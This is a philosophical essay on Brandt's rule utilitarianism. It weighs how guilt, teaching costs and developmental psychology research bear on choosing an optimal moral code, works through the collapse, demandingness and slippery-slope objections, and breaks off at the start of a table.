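Parents can condition a child to have bad values as well as good ones, so Brandt needed a way to criticize what people have learned. His test was cognitive psychotherapy, which exposes a person to relevant facts repeatedly and vividly. A rational desire would survive this exposure, which has to come at an appropriate time but needs no therapist. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, emphasizes that Brandt excluded the influence of anyone's prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificial aids such as relaxation.

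In his 1980 example, Brandt describes people who value achievement for its own sake because of how their parents reacted to report cards. The parents showered them with affection when they got good grades and "treated them coldly when they came home with Cs". Their underlying fear was of being unloved, and they came to value achievement because it seemed to protect them from that. Brandt called the value mistaken because it depends on the false assumption that achievement wins affection.

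Even if the child was right about his parents, he is mistaken to treat everyone else as if they were the same. Suppose that as an adult he is about to cancel dinner with friends to work late. He could remind himself, then and on many similar evenings, that these friends liked him before his promotion and have never asked about his sales figures. Psychologists call this discrimination, which means learning to respond differently to things one used to treat alike. Piper considers it the most important kind of unlearning for Brandt's argument. If the man's drive to achieve then fades, it was irrational, but some of it will remain if he simply enjoys being good at his job.

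Sam's aversion to hurting people should do better. It would tend to grow stronger if he thought vividly about the relevant facts, which are that blows hurt and that other people mind pain as much as he does. But if he avoided hitting only because he dreaded his mother's anger, the aversion might weaken once he reflected that she now lives two hundred miles away. The same rule could therefore pass the test in one person and fail it in another, depending on how they learned it.

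Brandt worried that his test might count almost all learned likings as irrational, including a fondness for Christmas carols or for one's own mother, since anyone can find some difference between a thing and whatever first made it pleasant. His answer was that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated reflection "would actually diminish it". Piper replies that this is no real distinction, because what would happen is just as hypothetical as what conceivably could. This reply is unconvincing, because a glass dropped on a pillow could conceivably break but wouldn't. The real difficulty is finding out what repeated reflection would do to a desire.

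The test may also count too few desires as irrational. Brandt accepted that some desires are learned so firmly in early childhood that nothing will remove them, and that his definition makes these rational. Sennett objects that an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his family and friends would then have a rational desire to drink. Piper doubts that someone who craves wealth because he grew up poor would stop wanting it after thinking about his childhood, and suggests that he might congratulate himself instead.

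This is a serious problem for a theory of moral teaching. Parents who start early enough might give a child a disgust at people of another caste that no amount of information will shift, and Brandt would have to call that disgust rational. He could still criticize the code that contains it, because of the harm it does. But cognitive psychotherapy can't reliably detect bad moral teaching when the teaching was thorough.

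### Explaining, punishing and withdrawing affection

In the 1960s the American psychologist Martin Hoffman began comparing what parents do after a child has hurt someone. Some use force, threats or the loss of privileges, which he called power assertion. Some turn cold or refuse to speak to the child, as the parents in Brandt's report-card example do over grades. Hoffman called this love withdrawal. Others explain what the act did to the other person, which he called induction. A parent using induction with Sam would make him look at the crying child and tell him that the push hurt her.

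Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein compared these methods in a 1967 study of seventh graders. Children tended to score higher on measures such as guilt and consideration for others if their mothers often used induction, and lower if their mothers often used power assertion. Love withdrawal had few consistent links with these measures. The pattern was clear mainly in middle-class families, so it may not hold for children in general.

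Hoffman thought induction works by directing a child's attention to the victim, which draws on the child's sympathy. He thought parents still needed to apply some pressure, since a child who feels none may not listen. But a frightened child thinks about the parent and his own punishment. This agrees with the earlier point about Sam's mother, though Hoffman reached this conclusion by studying families, while Brandt's account began with conditioning.

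Studies of this kind can't show that explaining causes the difference. Some children are easier to reason with, and their parents may explain more because it works. Parents are more likely to shout at a child who keeps hurting others. Parents and children also share genes, so a calm parent may have a calm child for reasons unrelated to discipline.

### Guilt and shame

Brandt's clause about guilt is broad enough to cover shame, but psychologists now usually distinguish the two by what the person condemns. Someone who feels guilty thinks he did a bad thing, while someone who feels ashamed thinks he is bad. Guilt tends to make people apologize and repair the damage, while shame more often makes them hide or blame somebody else. Culture also affects both emotions. *A Narrative Review about Prosocial and Antisocial Behavior in Childhood* reports that in 1946 the anthropologist Ruth Benedict contrasted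 the "guilt culture" of North America with the "shame culture" of Japan.

The difference appears early. In one experiment, toddlers believed they had broken an adult's favorite toy. Those who tried to fix it and owned up were later quicker to help the same adult with something else, and helped more often. According to a recent review, *The expression of self-conscious emotions and their motivational and communicative function*, another study found a similar link in children aged two to five.

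Guilt isn't always useful, however, because it can be much stronger than the situation warrants. Psychologists call this maladaptive guilt. The largest review of how shame and guilt relate to upbringing, *The parent–child relationship and child shame and guilt* (van Eickels, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), combined 633 correlations from 65 samples with 19,144 people. It compared positive features of the relationship, such as warmth and support, with dysfunctional ones, such as rejection and harsh discipline. A correlation of 0 means no association, and 1 means a perfect one.

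| | Positive relationship | Dysfunctional relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive guilt | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Maladaptive guilt | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Shame | −0.12 | 0.18 |

Children with better relationships with their parents had slightly more useful guilt and less shame. Children of harsh or rejecting parents had more shame and excessive guilt, but no more useful guilt.

These associations are small. With a correlation of 0.14, about 54 of every 100 children with above-average relationships would be above average in adaptive guilt, compared with 50 if there were no correlation. The results also varied widely between studies. Van Eickels and colleagues estimate that a similar new study could find this correlation to be anywhere from −0.06 to 0.32, so it might well find no association.

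Part of the link between harsh parents and shame may come from memory, since people who feel ashamed of themselves may remember their parents as colder than they were. More than 7,000 of the participants were adults describing their own childhoods, and the link was stronger when children rated their parents than when parents or observers did.

The review doesn't settle Hoffman's question, because it groups explanation with warmth and other good things parents do. Only three of its 58 studies measured induction by name, in samples of 270 young adults, 114 children of about twelve and 69 Portuguese children of about nine. Two others studied how shame relates to affection that depends on the child's behavior or performance, much as in Brandt's report-card example. There is even less research on the first few years, and *Parental socialization of guilt and shame in early childhood* notes that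 surprisingly little is known about how parents shape guilt and shame at that age.

Explanation therefore probably instils a conscience better than punishment, but the direct evidence is modest and the advantage may be small. The case against harshness is stronger, because harshness seems to bring extra shame and misplaced guilt without any extra guilt of the useful kind. That suffering should be counted among the burdens of teaching a code. Explanation has a burden too, since it takes longer than slapping a child. Parents also have to state the rule and give a reason for it, so a rule taught this way is hard to keep secret.

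### Do the parts of a conscience develop together?

The psychologist Grazyna Kochanska has followed groups of American children from toddlerhood, testing among other things whether they keep a rule when no adult is in the room. In a 1996 study, she and two colleagues tested the same children at about two or three and again at about four. Galvin and Stilwell (2003), in *Conscience in the Mental Health Professional*, report that the children regulated themselves better at the later age, when they also completed stories about moral dilemmas. Their responses matched both their conduct and their mothers' reports, and the older children included more guilt, empathy and making amends. So by four, many children have something like Brandt's motive and guilt, and those who have one tend to have the other.

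In 1979 Brandt added to the definition a belief that these feelings are justified, which presumably develops later than the feelings themselves. Galvin and Stilwell interviewed children aged 5 to 17 and found that how they justified keeping or breaking rules kept changing throughout those years. They call conscience "external" in children up to six and don't describe it as integrated until about sixteen.

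Kochanska's questionnaire for mothers, "My Child", comes close to measuring Brandt's three components separately. *Kindergarten children's attachment security, inhibitory control, and the internalization of rules* used four of its scales. One measures whether the child keeps rules when no adult is present, which is evidence of a motive. Another measures whether the child gets upset when, for example, a guest breaks a household rule, which is close to disapproval. The other two measure confession and making amends, which guilt usually leads people to do. The answers within each scale were fairly consistent, so each seems to measure something real.

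That doesn't show how far the components can vary independently. In 1994, Kochanska and her colleagues had found that mothers' answers fell into two broad groups, one about distress after wrongdoing and the other about self-control, making amends and concern about what other people do. On this evidence, motive and disapproval may be more closely connected to each other than either is to the pain of guilt. Children can feel miserable after every misdeed and still keep misbehaving, or behave well without feeling much misery. However, these were mothers' impressions, and a mother who thinks her son is good may rate him highly on everything except distress.

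Children also respond differently to the same teaching. Kochanska found in 1997 that gentle discipline predicted a stronger conscience in children who had been fearful as toddlers, but not in fearless ones. A secure and responsive relationship with the mother was a better predictor for the fearless children. Mild disapproval may be enough to make a timid child attend to what he did, while a bold child hardly notices it and has to want to cooperate. Galvin and Stilwell also report that children maltreated early in life had delays in more areas of conscience than those maltreated later or not at all. A society that taught every child the same way would therefore still produce consciences of quite different strengths.

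These findings suggest that the motive doesn't depend very closely on the pain, which is encouraging for a guilt-free code. But it's hard to tell from these studies, because they count efforts or wishes to make amends as signs of guilt. Researchers count a toddler as guilty if he tries to mend the toy, and one widely used questionnaire gives older children and adults a high guilt score for wanting to make up for what they did. Harman's woman, who apologizes and repairs the harm without suffering over it, would get a high score too. The link between guilt and helping could therefore come entirely from her kind of concern. To find out, researchers would need to measure how bad people feel separately from what they want to do about it, and see which predicts whether they keep their next promise.

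## Choosing the best code when guilt and teaching have costs

Brandt's test of right action takes into account motives, guilt and the work of instilling them. Under his 1988 criterion, which Carson quotes in *Brandt on Utilitarianism and the Foundations of Ethics*, right acts are those "permitted by the moral code optimal for the society of the agent". The optimal code is the one with the highest expected welfare after subtracting burdens such as guilt and teaching, and it may differ a good deal from the society's current code.

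A code can permit many acts in the same situation, whereas act utilitarianism counts only one as right, unless two tie for best. Once the householder has paid the boy, he may garden, read or visit his sister, although one of these would probably do slightly more good than the others.

### What goes into the sum

To find the optimal code, one has to compare whole codes by what would happen if people had them. In the passage from 1979 that Piper quotes in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, Brandt sets a code's effects on behavior against three costs. Adding assurance, which he discussed later in the same book, gives this sum:

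Value of a code = (better conduct + assurance) − (lost freedom + guilt costs + teaching costs)

Better conduct benefits other people because those who hold the code act differently. The boy, for example, gets his pay. Assurance is the benefit of being able to count on that conduct, which lets the boy mow without worrying. Lost freedom is what people give up when conscience holds them back, including whatever the householder would have bought with the money. Brandt counted the happiness of all sentient creatures, so the benefits can go to people far outside the society that bears the burdens.

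If a code were a list of rules, we would overlook most of these costs. Writing down "keep your promises" takes seconds and hurts nobody. As University of San Diego's *Utilitarianism* points out, rules by themselves don't cause anything, so to rank lists by their results, we have to ask what would happen if people followed them. We would then see only that the boy has his wages and the householder has less to spend.

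The other costs follow from Brandt's definition of a code. Children aren't born with an intrinsic motive to keep promises, so someone has to spend years instilling it. People who have the motive feel guilty when they act against it, and sometimes when they have done nothing wrong. Aversions also spread to similar acts, so people can lose the freedom to do things that no rule forbids. Someone with a very strong aversion to lying, for example, may be unable to enjoy poker or plan a surprise party. Disapproval is also unpleasant to receive and takes effort to express.

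### How strong should an aversion be?

Kaplow and Shavell (2007) formally modeled a comparison of this kind in *Moral Rules, the Moral Sentiments, and Behavior*. Suppose someone gains *u* from an act that harms others by *h*, and has learned to feel guilt of strength *g* about such acts. He commits the act only if *u* exceeds *g*. Each act that people still commit adds *u* − *h* − *g* to welfare. Instilling the guilt reduces welfare by *a*(*g*), which rises with *g*. The best strength of guilt is the one that maximizes total welfare.

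For example, suppose 100 people each have one chance a year to gain by breaking a promise. Sixty would gain 2 units, thirty would gain 5, and ten would gain 20. Each broken promise does 8 units of harm to others, including the damage to trust, and teaching costs 5 units for each unit of strength.

| Strength of aversion | Promises broken | Gain to breakers | Harm to others | Guilt | Teaching | Total |
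|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 470 | 800 | 0 | 0 | −330 |
| 3 | 40 | 350 | 320 | 120 | 15 | −105 |
| 6 | 10 | 200 | 80 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 105 | −105 |

A strength of 6 does best of these four. The weak aversion causes the most guilt, because 40 people break their promises. Doubling its strength halves the guilt, since most people now keep their word. The column of gains reflects lost freedom, falling from 470 to 200 because 90 people give up something they wanted.

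At a strength of 6, ten people still break their promises, and each gains more than anyone else loses. They do what is best overall but feel guilty anyway, because the aversion is to a whole kind of act, including the cases where it does more good than harm. An aversion of strength 21 would stop them and so spare them the guilt, but the town would lose the benefit of those ten acts and have to put much more into teaching.

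An economist would normally tax broken promises at 8, the harm each one does. An aversion of 8 would prevent no more broken promises than an aversion of 6, and would add 20 units of guilt and 10 of teaching costs. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that the best moral sanction can be more lenient than the best tax. With other numbers it can be harsher, if a little more severity would stop nearly everyone and so leave hardly anybody feeling guilty.

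In the model, people refrain because they expect to feel guilty, whereas Brandt thought they had an intrinsic motive. This difference changes the costs in the example but not what people do. If most people could be like Harman's woman, who cares about her promises without being prone to guilt, every entry in the guilt column would be zero and the total for a strength of 6 would rise from 30 to 90.

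### Two codes and the cost of teaching them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two imaginary codes. Code A is fairly simple and undemanding, and it would have an expected value of *n* once people accepted it. Code B is more complicated and demanding, and would have a value of *n* + 5. But it costs 1 unit to instil A and 7 to instil B:

- Code A is worth *n* − 1.
- Code B is worth (*n* + 5) − 7, or *n* − 2.

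A is therefore the better code by 1 unit. B would be better by 5 for a society that already had it and never needed to teach it again, but no society is in that position, because every generation of children starts without a code. (The example takes for granted that the teaching works, which some later rule consequentialists do not assume.)

The result depends on how good the teachers are. If someone found a way to instil B at a cost of 5 units, it would be worth *n* and become the optimal code, and some acts that had been right would then be wrong. At a cost of 6, the two codes would tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests breaking such a tie by choosing the code closer to conventional morality, because social changes often have unforeseen effects, most of which seem to be bad.

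The cost of teaching a code also depends on who is being taught. Moore's *The Utilitarian Ethics of R. B. Brandt* reads Brandt as counting the cost of changing people's existing consciences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a sexist society would then have a reason to keep its sexist rules just because people had already learned them, and that the best code for Mississippi in the 1960s might differ from the best code for Michigan. It proposes counting only the cost of teaching children who have no moral code yet. Critics ask who would teach them, since the first teachers must either have somehow acquired the ideal code or find that it conflicts with their own. This is a real cost, but it falls mainly on one generation, while the benefits could last for many. Counting only the cost of teaching children therefore seems better for deciding which acts are wrong, though anyone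 planning a reform has to consider people who already have a moral code.

### Adding exceptions to a promise

Code B has high costs partly because it is complicated. We can see how complicated the optimal code could be by adding exceptions one at a time to the rule "keep your promises". Suppose the plain rule has a net value of 100 units a year to a town. Each exception improves conduct in the cases it was meant for, but people will also use it when they shouldn't, others will trust promises a little less, and children will have more to learn. Each exception is also harder to teach than the last, because children have to distinguish it from all the earlier ones.

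| Exception added | Better conduct | Misuse and lost trust | Teaching | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 100 |
| Keeping the promise would put someone in serious danger | 40 | −3 | −2 | 135 |
| Someone obtained the promise by threats or lies | 15 | −2 | −3 | 145 |
| The other person has already broken his side of the bargain | 10 | −3 | −4 | 148 |
| Keeping the promise has become much harder than anyone expected | 12 | −10 | −5 | 145 |
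| Nobody would find out, and breaking the promise would do slightly more good | 4 | −25 | −6 | 118 |

The best of these rules has three exceptions. The fourth exception would do more good than the third in the cases it was meant for, but its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. The householder's reason for sending the money to Unicef falls under the fifth, which would improve some acts but is a bad exception to teach, so he still has to pay the boy.

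Brandt might not have needed to teach the first exception separately, since a stronger aversion to leaving someone in danger would have the same effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar suggestion by the philosopher Christopher Woodard, who thinks that a rule about preventing disasters marks the point at which people's ordinary reason to prevent harm outweighs other reasons, rather than giving them a new kind of reason.

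If a code were a list that people followed perfectly, only the column for better conduct would matter. All five exceptions would improve the rule, raising its value to 181, and so would any other exception for a case where breaking a promise did more good. We would keep adding exceptions until the rule required people to do whatever did the most good. The notes from the University of San Diego also state directly that the one rule that guarantees the best results if everyone always follows it is "Whatever happens, do whatever maximizes utility!"

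This is the collapse objection. David Lyons made an influential version of it in 1965, when many rule utilitarians still ranked rules by the results of compliance. If he was right, rule utilitarianism can't give a better answer about the lawn, and there is no reason to prefer the more complicated theory.

People don't follow rules perfectly, and learning them takes effort. A householder who has promised to pay a boy but is short of money will easily persuade himself that paying has become much harder than he expected. The boy can foresee this, so he has less reason to rely on any promise. Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Moral Rules and the Moral Sentiments*, add that guilt must arise almost automatically to restrain anyone. If people had to make a complicated assessment before feeling guilty, they would often find a way to excuse themselves. Children also learn much of their morality when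 they are too young to make such assessments.

This reply succeeds if a code consists of dispositions that people have to acquire, but it depends on what those people are like. If the misuse and lost trust caused by the fourth exception fell from 10 to 6, the exception would produce a net gain of one unit and belong in the best rule. If people never deceived themselves, trusted one another completely and learned new clauses without effort, the fifth exception would belong there too, and rule utilitarianism would collapse into act utilitarianism.

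The fifth exception seems safe to reject for actual people. Even if Singer and Lewis are right that trust would survive among act utilitarians, some people would still misuse the exception, and everyone would have to learn it. The fourth is much harder to judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that calculations of expected good will often be "quite impressionistic and imprecise". The reply therefore gives good grounds for thinking the two theories differ about some acts, but we can't use it to identify exactly which ones.

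The limit on complexity also applies to rule utilitarians' own arguments. When a critic describes a case in which a simple rule gives a terrible answer, rule utilitarians often propose a better rule and assume that the ideal code would contain it. Moore observes in *The Utilitarian Ethics of R. B. Brandt* that rules devised to silence objections tend to be complex, so they are unlikely to belong to a code meant for everyone. A rule utilitarian who says that people could never learn the critic's exceptions can't then assume that they could learn his own.

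Critics also object that if rule utilitarianism avoids collapse, it is incoherent, because it sometimes forbids the act that would do the most good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the theory claims only that we should choose rules for their consequences and that those rules determine what is wrong, and that neither claim commits anyone to doing the most good on every occasion. The entry concedes that this defense is weaker when the argument for the theory starts from a commitment to judging things by their consequences. Brandt is open to this objection because his perfectly benevolent person wants as much happiness as possible. He could answer that such a person wants people, himself included, to have a certain kind of conscience, and must accept that this conscience will sometimes prevent the best act.

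### Which acts deserve guilt

In his 1980 address, Brandt gave two lists that show what he expected from the comparison. He thought that informed, rational people would not want anyone to feel guilty about:

- enjoying himself on the Sabbath
- homosexual contacts, when he can enjoy no other kind of sex
- smoking marijuana or even using cocaine, if these are actually harmless

He also thought they wouldn't want people to feel so much moral revulsion at suicide that they go through agony they could have avoided. On the other hand, they would want people to feel guilty about:

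- assaulting others without provocation
- letting others go hungry when something can be done about it
- insulting or humiliating others
- theft, deception and rape
- discrimination on grounds of sex, race or age

His objection to the guilt on the first list was that "it is pointless, and it causes needless suffering." If an act harms nobody, preventing it neither improves conduct nor gives people useful assurance, so only the costs remain and the total is negative, whatever the exact figures. Preventing rape or assault has very large benefits, and the freedom people lose is worth little by comparison.

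In his remark about suicide, Brandt objected to revulsion so strong that it causes great suffering, which leaves open whether a milder reluctance might do some good. The phrase "without provocation" also makes sense as a way of limiting guilt. Kaplow and Shavell point out that most people can't restrain themselves in some settings where they have to defend themselves, so making them feel guilty would cause suffering without changing their behavior much.

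Brandt said the first list would be obvious if we went over the details, but he didn't go over them. A defender of the Sabbath could argue that a little guilt protects a day of rest that workers would otherwise lose to competition. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that guilt can also help people who give in to temptation at the expense of their own future, and Brandt allowed that conscience might restrain people from harming themselves. His list may still be right, but each item depends on a claim about what the guilt achieves, a condition Brandt made explicit for cocaine.

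The second list also depends on facts. Many philosophers think this is the wrong basis for it, because humiliating people would be wrong even if allowing it somehow made a society happier. Brandt could answer only that no society we know of is like that, and that a code permitting humiliation would cause a great deal of misery in any of them. That is probably true, but it doesn't make the prohibition on humiliation as certain as most people think it is.

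### How much a duty to help can demand

Brandt's second list includes guilt about letting others go hungry "when something can be done about it", which is nearly always the case. Mulgan (1994), in *The Demands of Consequentialism*, describes a woman called Affluent, who already gives a significant amount to charity. She can afford either a further donation to a reputable aid organization or music lessons for her children. She buys the lessons, knowing that the money would have done far more good as a donation.

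Her choice is wrong by the act utilitarian's criterion. Brandt would instead ask how much the optimal code requires people in her position to give. Children begin by caring mostly about themselves and a few others, so teaching them to make large sacrifices for strangers takes a lot of work. Complete impartiality might also leave people caring only weakly about anyone, as many utilitarians since Sidgwick have assumed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that at some point the cost of making people more impartial outweighs the benefit.

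That point is much harder to locate. Suppose the 1,000 adults of a town could learn to feel obliged to give away either a tenth of their income or half of it. After subtracting the giver's loss, giving a tenth does 20 units of good and giving half does 80. If the code requires a tenth, 900 people give it, while the other 100 give nothing and suffer 5 units of guilt each. The total is 17,500 units before teaching costs.

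Suppose the code requires half, and only 150 people manage it while the other 850 feel guilty. If those 850 are so discouraged that they give nothing, the total falls to 7,750. But if 750 of them still give a tenth, and feel guilty about the rest, it rises to 22,750. The more demanding code would then be better, unless teaching it cost over 5,250 more.

So the case for a moderate duty depends largely on what people do when they fall short. It also depends on how many people need help, and a gift to someone very poor can do so much good that the giver's guilt seems small beside it. Thomas Carson, who admired Brandt's work, argued in 1991 that rule consequentialism is extremely demanding in the real world, and Hooker replied that it is still much less demanding than act utilitarianism. Mulgan examined several consequentialist theories, including Brandt's and Hooker's, and found no adequate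 answer to this objection in any of them. Hooker's claim is plausible, but the duty could still require far more of Affluent than she would expect.

The 750 people who give a tenth and feel guilty about it raise another problem. In *Deontic Moral Experience*, Ingram (2018) describes Roger, a middle-income American who becomes convinced that he must do the most good with every act. He gives up restaurants, fashionable clothes and vacations, donates all his spare income and spends his evenings at a soup kitchen. Then he moves to a country suffering from famine and disease, where he sleeps five hours a night and wonders whether he could manage on four. He always feels guilty because he could always have done more.

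Ingram distinguishes this from the usual complaint that utilitarianism demands too much. Roger is willing to make the sacrifices, but they don't relieve his guilt. People feel guilty when they think they have failed in a duty, so a theory that makes almost every act a failure will cause chronic guilt in anyone who sincerely believes it.

Derek Parfit suggested that a person can act wrongly without being to blame. For example, a mother may do less than the most good because she loves her child, and that love may belong to the best set of motives she could have. Mulgan doubts that this helps Affluent, because she has known for a long time that she would face such choices and could have tried to become more impartial. Ingram, who doubts that the idea would help Roger either, proposes instead that a person's duty is to become more benevolent, and that the act that does the most good is merely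 what someone with perfect information would advise.

Brandt doesn't need to separate wrongness from guilt in this way, since the same code determines both. If the optimal code requires people to give a tenth, Affluent does nothing wrong by giving that much and then paying for music lessons, and she has no reason to feel guilty. But his theory treats chronic guilt only as a harm to weigh against a code's benefits, so the optimal code could still cause it. In the town where 750 people failed to give half but still gave a tenth, the more demanding code was better even after counting their guilt against it.

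Kaplow and Shavell give two reasons to doubt that such a code would be optimal. They assume that people can feel only so much guilt before it starts to lose its effect, as many repeated experiences do. People who felt guilty about every restaurant meal might then be less troubled by guilt when they were cruel to someone. They also argue that guilt works best when most people can follow the rule, because then few people feel guilty. When only a few people can do what is best, it is better to let those few feel virtuous than to make everyone else feel guilty.

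The town could therefore teach people to feel guilty about giving less than a tenth and to admire those who give half. If admiration moved as many people as guilt had, 150 would give half, 750 would give a tenth with a clear conscience, and only 100 would feel guilty. The total would be 26,500, even without counting the pleasure of being admired. Admiration might well move fewer people than guilt, but up to 62 of the 150 could give a tenth instead of half and the town would still do better than it did by making 850 people feel guilty.

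## Judging acts by a conscience that people do not yet have

Brandt compared codes by imagining each one already in people's consciences and then adding up the benefits and burdens. But nobody has the optimal code yet, and perhaps nobody could acquire all of it. Trianosky argued in 1978 that theories like Brandt's therefore ignore the important question of what happens to people who try to learn all of a code's rules together.

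### A permission that weakens a prohibition

Trianosky's example is voluntary euthanasia, the killing of patients who ask to die. Opponents often argue that if people came to accept it, they would gradually lose their inhibitions about killing patients who hadn't asked, and eventually about killing anyone society found a nuisance. Trianosky thought many slippery-slope arguments "wildly implausible", but he saw some truth in this kind. Parents and teachers have only clumsy ways of shaping attitudes, so if they encourage a relaxed attitude toward one form of killing, they will probably encourage it toward similar forms too. Brandt could hardly dismiss this, since he thought likes and dislikes spread to similar things.

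The objection has four steps:

1. An act is right if and only if it is allowed by the code whose acceptance in the agent's society would produce the most welfare.
2. People accept a code only if they have motives that support every one of its rules.
3. Take a code that permits voluntary euthanasia and forbids involuntary euthanasia. To ask what would happen if people accepted it, we must suppose, by step 2, that they are strongly averse to involuntary euthanasia.
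4. The opponents predict that people who learned the permission would lose this aversion. Their prediction can't count against the code, because we have already supposed that people have the aversion.

So even if the opponents are right about the psychology and trying to teach the code would be a disaster, the code's ranking doesn't change. Trianosky traced this problem to acceptance being "a success notion". Anyone who asks what would happen if people accepted a code has assumed that the teaching worked.

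Defining acceptance by conduct doesn't help, because we would then have to suppose that people usually refrain from involuntary euthanasia. The problem isn't limited to utilitarians, since someone who ranked codes by how justly or bravely people would act if they accepted them would make the same assumption. The assumption also hides conflicts between a code and people's self-interest or love for their families. Trianosky called the difficulty "devastating" because he couldn't see why we should follow a code that would be excellent if people accepted all of it, when they can't.

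Whitt (1984), in *Acceptance and the Problem of Slippery-Slope Insensitivity in Rule-Utilitarianism*, treats slippery-slope arguments as warnings about the transition from one code to another. Some are, but Trianosky had explicitly set those aside. Children born long after a reform would still have to learn that doctors may kill patients who ask to die and must not kill the others. If learning the permission makes it harder to care about the prohibition, the problem will recur in every generation.

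### Three repairs

A defender might point out that people can accept a code to different degrees. If the permission reduced their aversion to involuntary euthanasia from a strength of 40 to 30, they would still accept the code, and we could count the loss against it. Trianosky replied that the theory would then, paradoxically, count a small loss of motivation but ignore a total one, because people whose aversion fell to zero would no longer accept the code. The most important slippery-slope arguments predict large losses, which would leave people with motives too weak to count as accepting the code.

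Brandt has a better reply than this, because he made the strength of each motive part of the code. A conscience that permits voluntary euthanasia and has an aversion of 30 to involuntary euthanasia is a different code from one with the same permission and an aversion of 2. If people can't acquire the first, he can leave it out and compare the second, including all its bad effects, to a code that forbids both kinds of euthanasia. Slippery-slope arguments would matter a great deal in that comparison.

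But suppose the code with the weak aversion were still the best, because the permission spared many people a terrible death and few doctors abused it. That code would then set the standard. A doctor who killed an unwilling patient for an inheritance might have an aversion of 2, which is all the code requires, and on Brandt's account of excuses he would hardly be to blame. We want to say that he fell short of the code he had learned, but we can't if the code is simply whatever conscience the teaching left people with.

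Another repair uses Brandt's 1963 requirement that the code be learnable. But a doctor can know exactly which killings the code forbids and still not care enough to obey it.

The remaining repair, based on a suggestion by John Rawls, excludes any code in which accepting one part would make it psychologically impossible to accept another. Trianosky agreed that this makes slippery-slope arguments relevant, but objected that a single successful one would eliminate a code, however much good the code did otherwise. He thought the best code might recommend heroic sacrifices that the average person could never be moved to make, because people would make more of them than if the code did not recommend them. It might also include a rule that weakened something minor, such as the motive to do small favors.

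For the same reason, Brandt didn't think everyone had to be able to learn the whole code. He supposed that most golf and bridge players couldn't learn the complicated tournament rules, and that this is no objection to the rules. Whitt suspects that ordinary players can learn them, and adds that if only a gifted minority could learn part of a moral code, it is hard to see how general acceptance of that code could do the most good. Whitt seems to be right about golf, but the point about heroic sacrifices doesn't depend on it. Most people can understand such a recommendation, and a few will be moved by it.

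### Does it help to count the difficulty as a cost?

Trianosky wanted slippery-slope arguments to have some force without always being decisive. Brandt could give them this role by saying that a code takes more teaching when its rules undermine each other. If the permission for voluntary euthanasia weakens people's other aversions to killing, teachers must work harder to restore them, and this extra work counts against the code without necessarily ruling it out.

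This answers part of the objection. To see what it leaves out, suppose a strict code forbidding all euthanasia does a society 100 units of good, and a permissive code would do 130 if everyone had all its motives. The figures are invented, and each total already allows for ordinary teaching.

| Code and teaching | Good done | Harm from weakened aversions | Extra teaching | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
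| Strict code, ordinary teaching | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Permissive code, taught until every motive is secure | 130 | 0 | 45 | 85 |
| Permissive code, ordinary teaching | 130 | 12 | 0 | 118 |

If we rank codes by what it costs to get people to accept them fully, we compare the first two rows and choose the strict code. But no sensible society would spend 45 units to prevent 12 units of harm. It would teach the permissive code in the ordinary way and accept the results. If the harm in the last row were 40 instead of 12, the total would be 90 and the strict code would be better. The choice depends on what happens when the teaching partly fails, which we can't learn from the cost of complete success. Where no amount of teaching could succeed completely, counting the cost of complete success has the same effect as the requirement that Trianosky rejected.

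### Ranking codes by the results of teaching them

Trianosky suggested that we might instead evaluate the results of promulgating a code, meaning systematically trying to instil it, without assuming that the attempt succeeds. Tim Mulgan, Dale Miller and Timothy Miller have since developed similar theories. In the teaching formulation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, an act is wrong if it is forbidden by the code that would produce the most expected good if taught to everyone. "Everyone" excludes people with severe deficits in understanding or motivation. Of the rest, some will learn slightly different rules from those they were taught, some will care too little to follow them, and a few will become moral skeptics.

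The second step of Trianosky's objection no longer holds for such a theory. People can be taught a rule without gaining a motive to follow it, so if teaching children that voluntary euthanasia is permissible would make them careless about other killing, that harm counts against teaching it. The theory also still condemns the doctor who kills for an inheritance, because the code that he and everyone else learned forbids it, even if the lessons had little effect on him.

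The Millers came to this view partly through a dispute about numbers. If we don't assume that everyone accepts a code, we have to say how many people do. Instead of Hooker's 90 percent, Ridge proposed averaging a code's results over every possible level of acceptance. Timothy Miller (2015), in *Solving Rule-Consequentialism's Acceptance Rate Problem*, counts four such proposals. In one, Holly Smith imagines a generation of teachers choosing between two codes. The first would do more good than the second if everybody accepted the code being taught. But the first does the most good when about 80 percent of people accept it, the second does the most good at about 75 percent, and the second's best result is better than the first's. The teachers would choose the second and aim for 75 percent, because the effort of persuading the rest would outweigh the benefit.

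Teachers choose what to say and how hard to press it, but they can't choose exactly what proportion of children will be convinced. Smith notes that harsher methods may convince more of them but reduce welfare more. A complete comparison would therefore rank each code together with a way of teaching it, as the table does with the two versions of the permissive code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the teaching has to succeed well enough to give people a good degree of cooperation and security, but needn't reach an exact figure.

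*From Compliance, to Acceptance, to Teaching* (2020) argues that the usual reasons for ranking codes by acceptance actually favor ranking them by teaching. Ranking by acceptance, like ranking by compliance, leaves out some of a code's effects, in this case those on people who learn it badly. However, *Acceptance Based or Teaching Based Rule Consequentialism* (2024) concludes that teaching formulations are no better than acceptance ones, given certain requirements that the theory should ideally meet. The teaching version does have a clear advantage on slippery slopes, at least.

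### What do the others believe?

Smith also pointed out that a code's results depend on the people who don't accept it. Suppose 60 percent of a society accepts a rule that people must repay all their debts. We can't work out what would happen without knowing what the other 40 percent would do. Some might repay their debts except when it would leave them destitute. Others might think honor requires them to pay back double. Someone might hold a code that permits killing inconvenient creditors, and many would do whatever suited them.

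Smith shows that these differences can affect some codes more than others and so change their ranking. In her example, two people face the same choice, and only one of them accepts the society's code. Code 1 requires an act worth 100 units. Code 2 requires an act worth 90, which is also the selfish choice. The society's old morality requires an act worth only 10. The person who rejects the code suffers 5 units of guilt, and another 25 units of social disapproval if others can see that he isn't following it.

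| The person who rejects the code follows | Total under Code 1 | Total under Code 2 |
|---|---|---|
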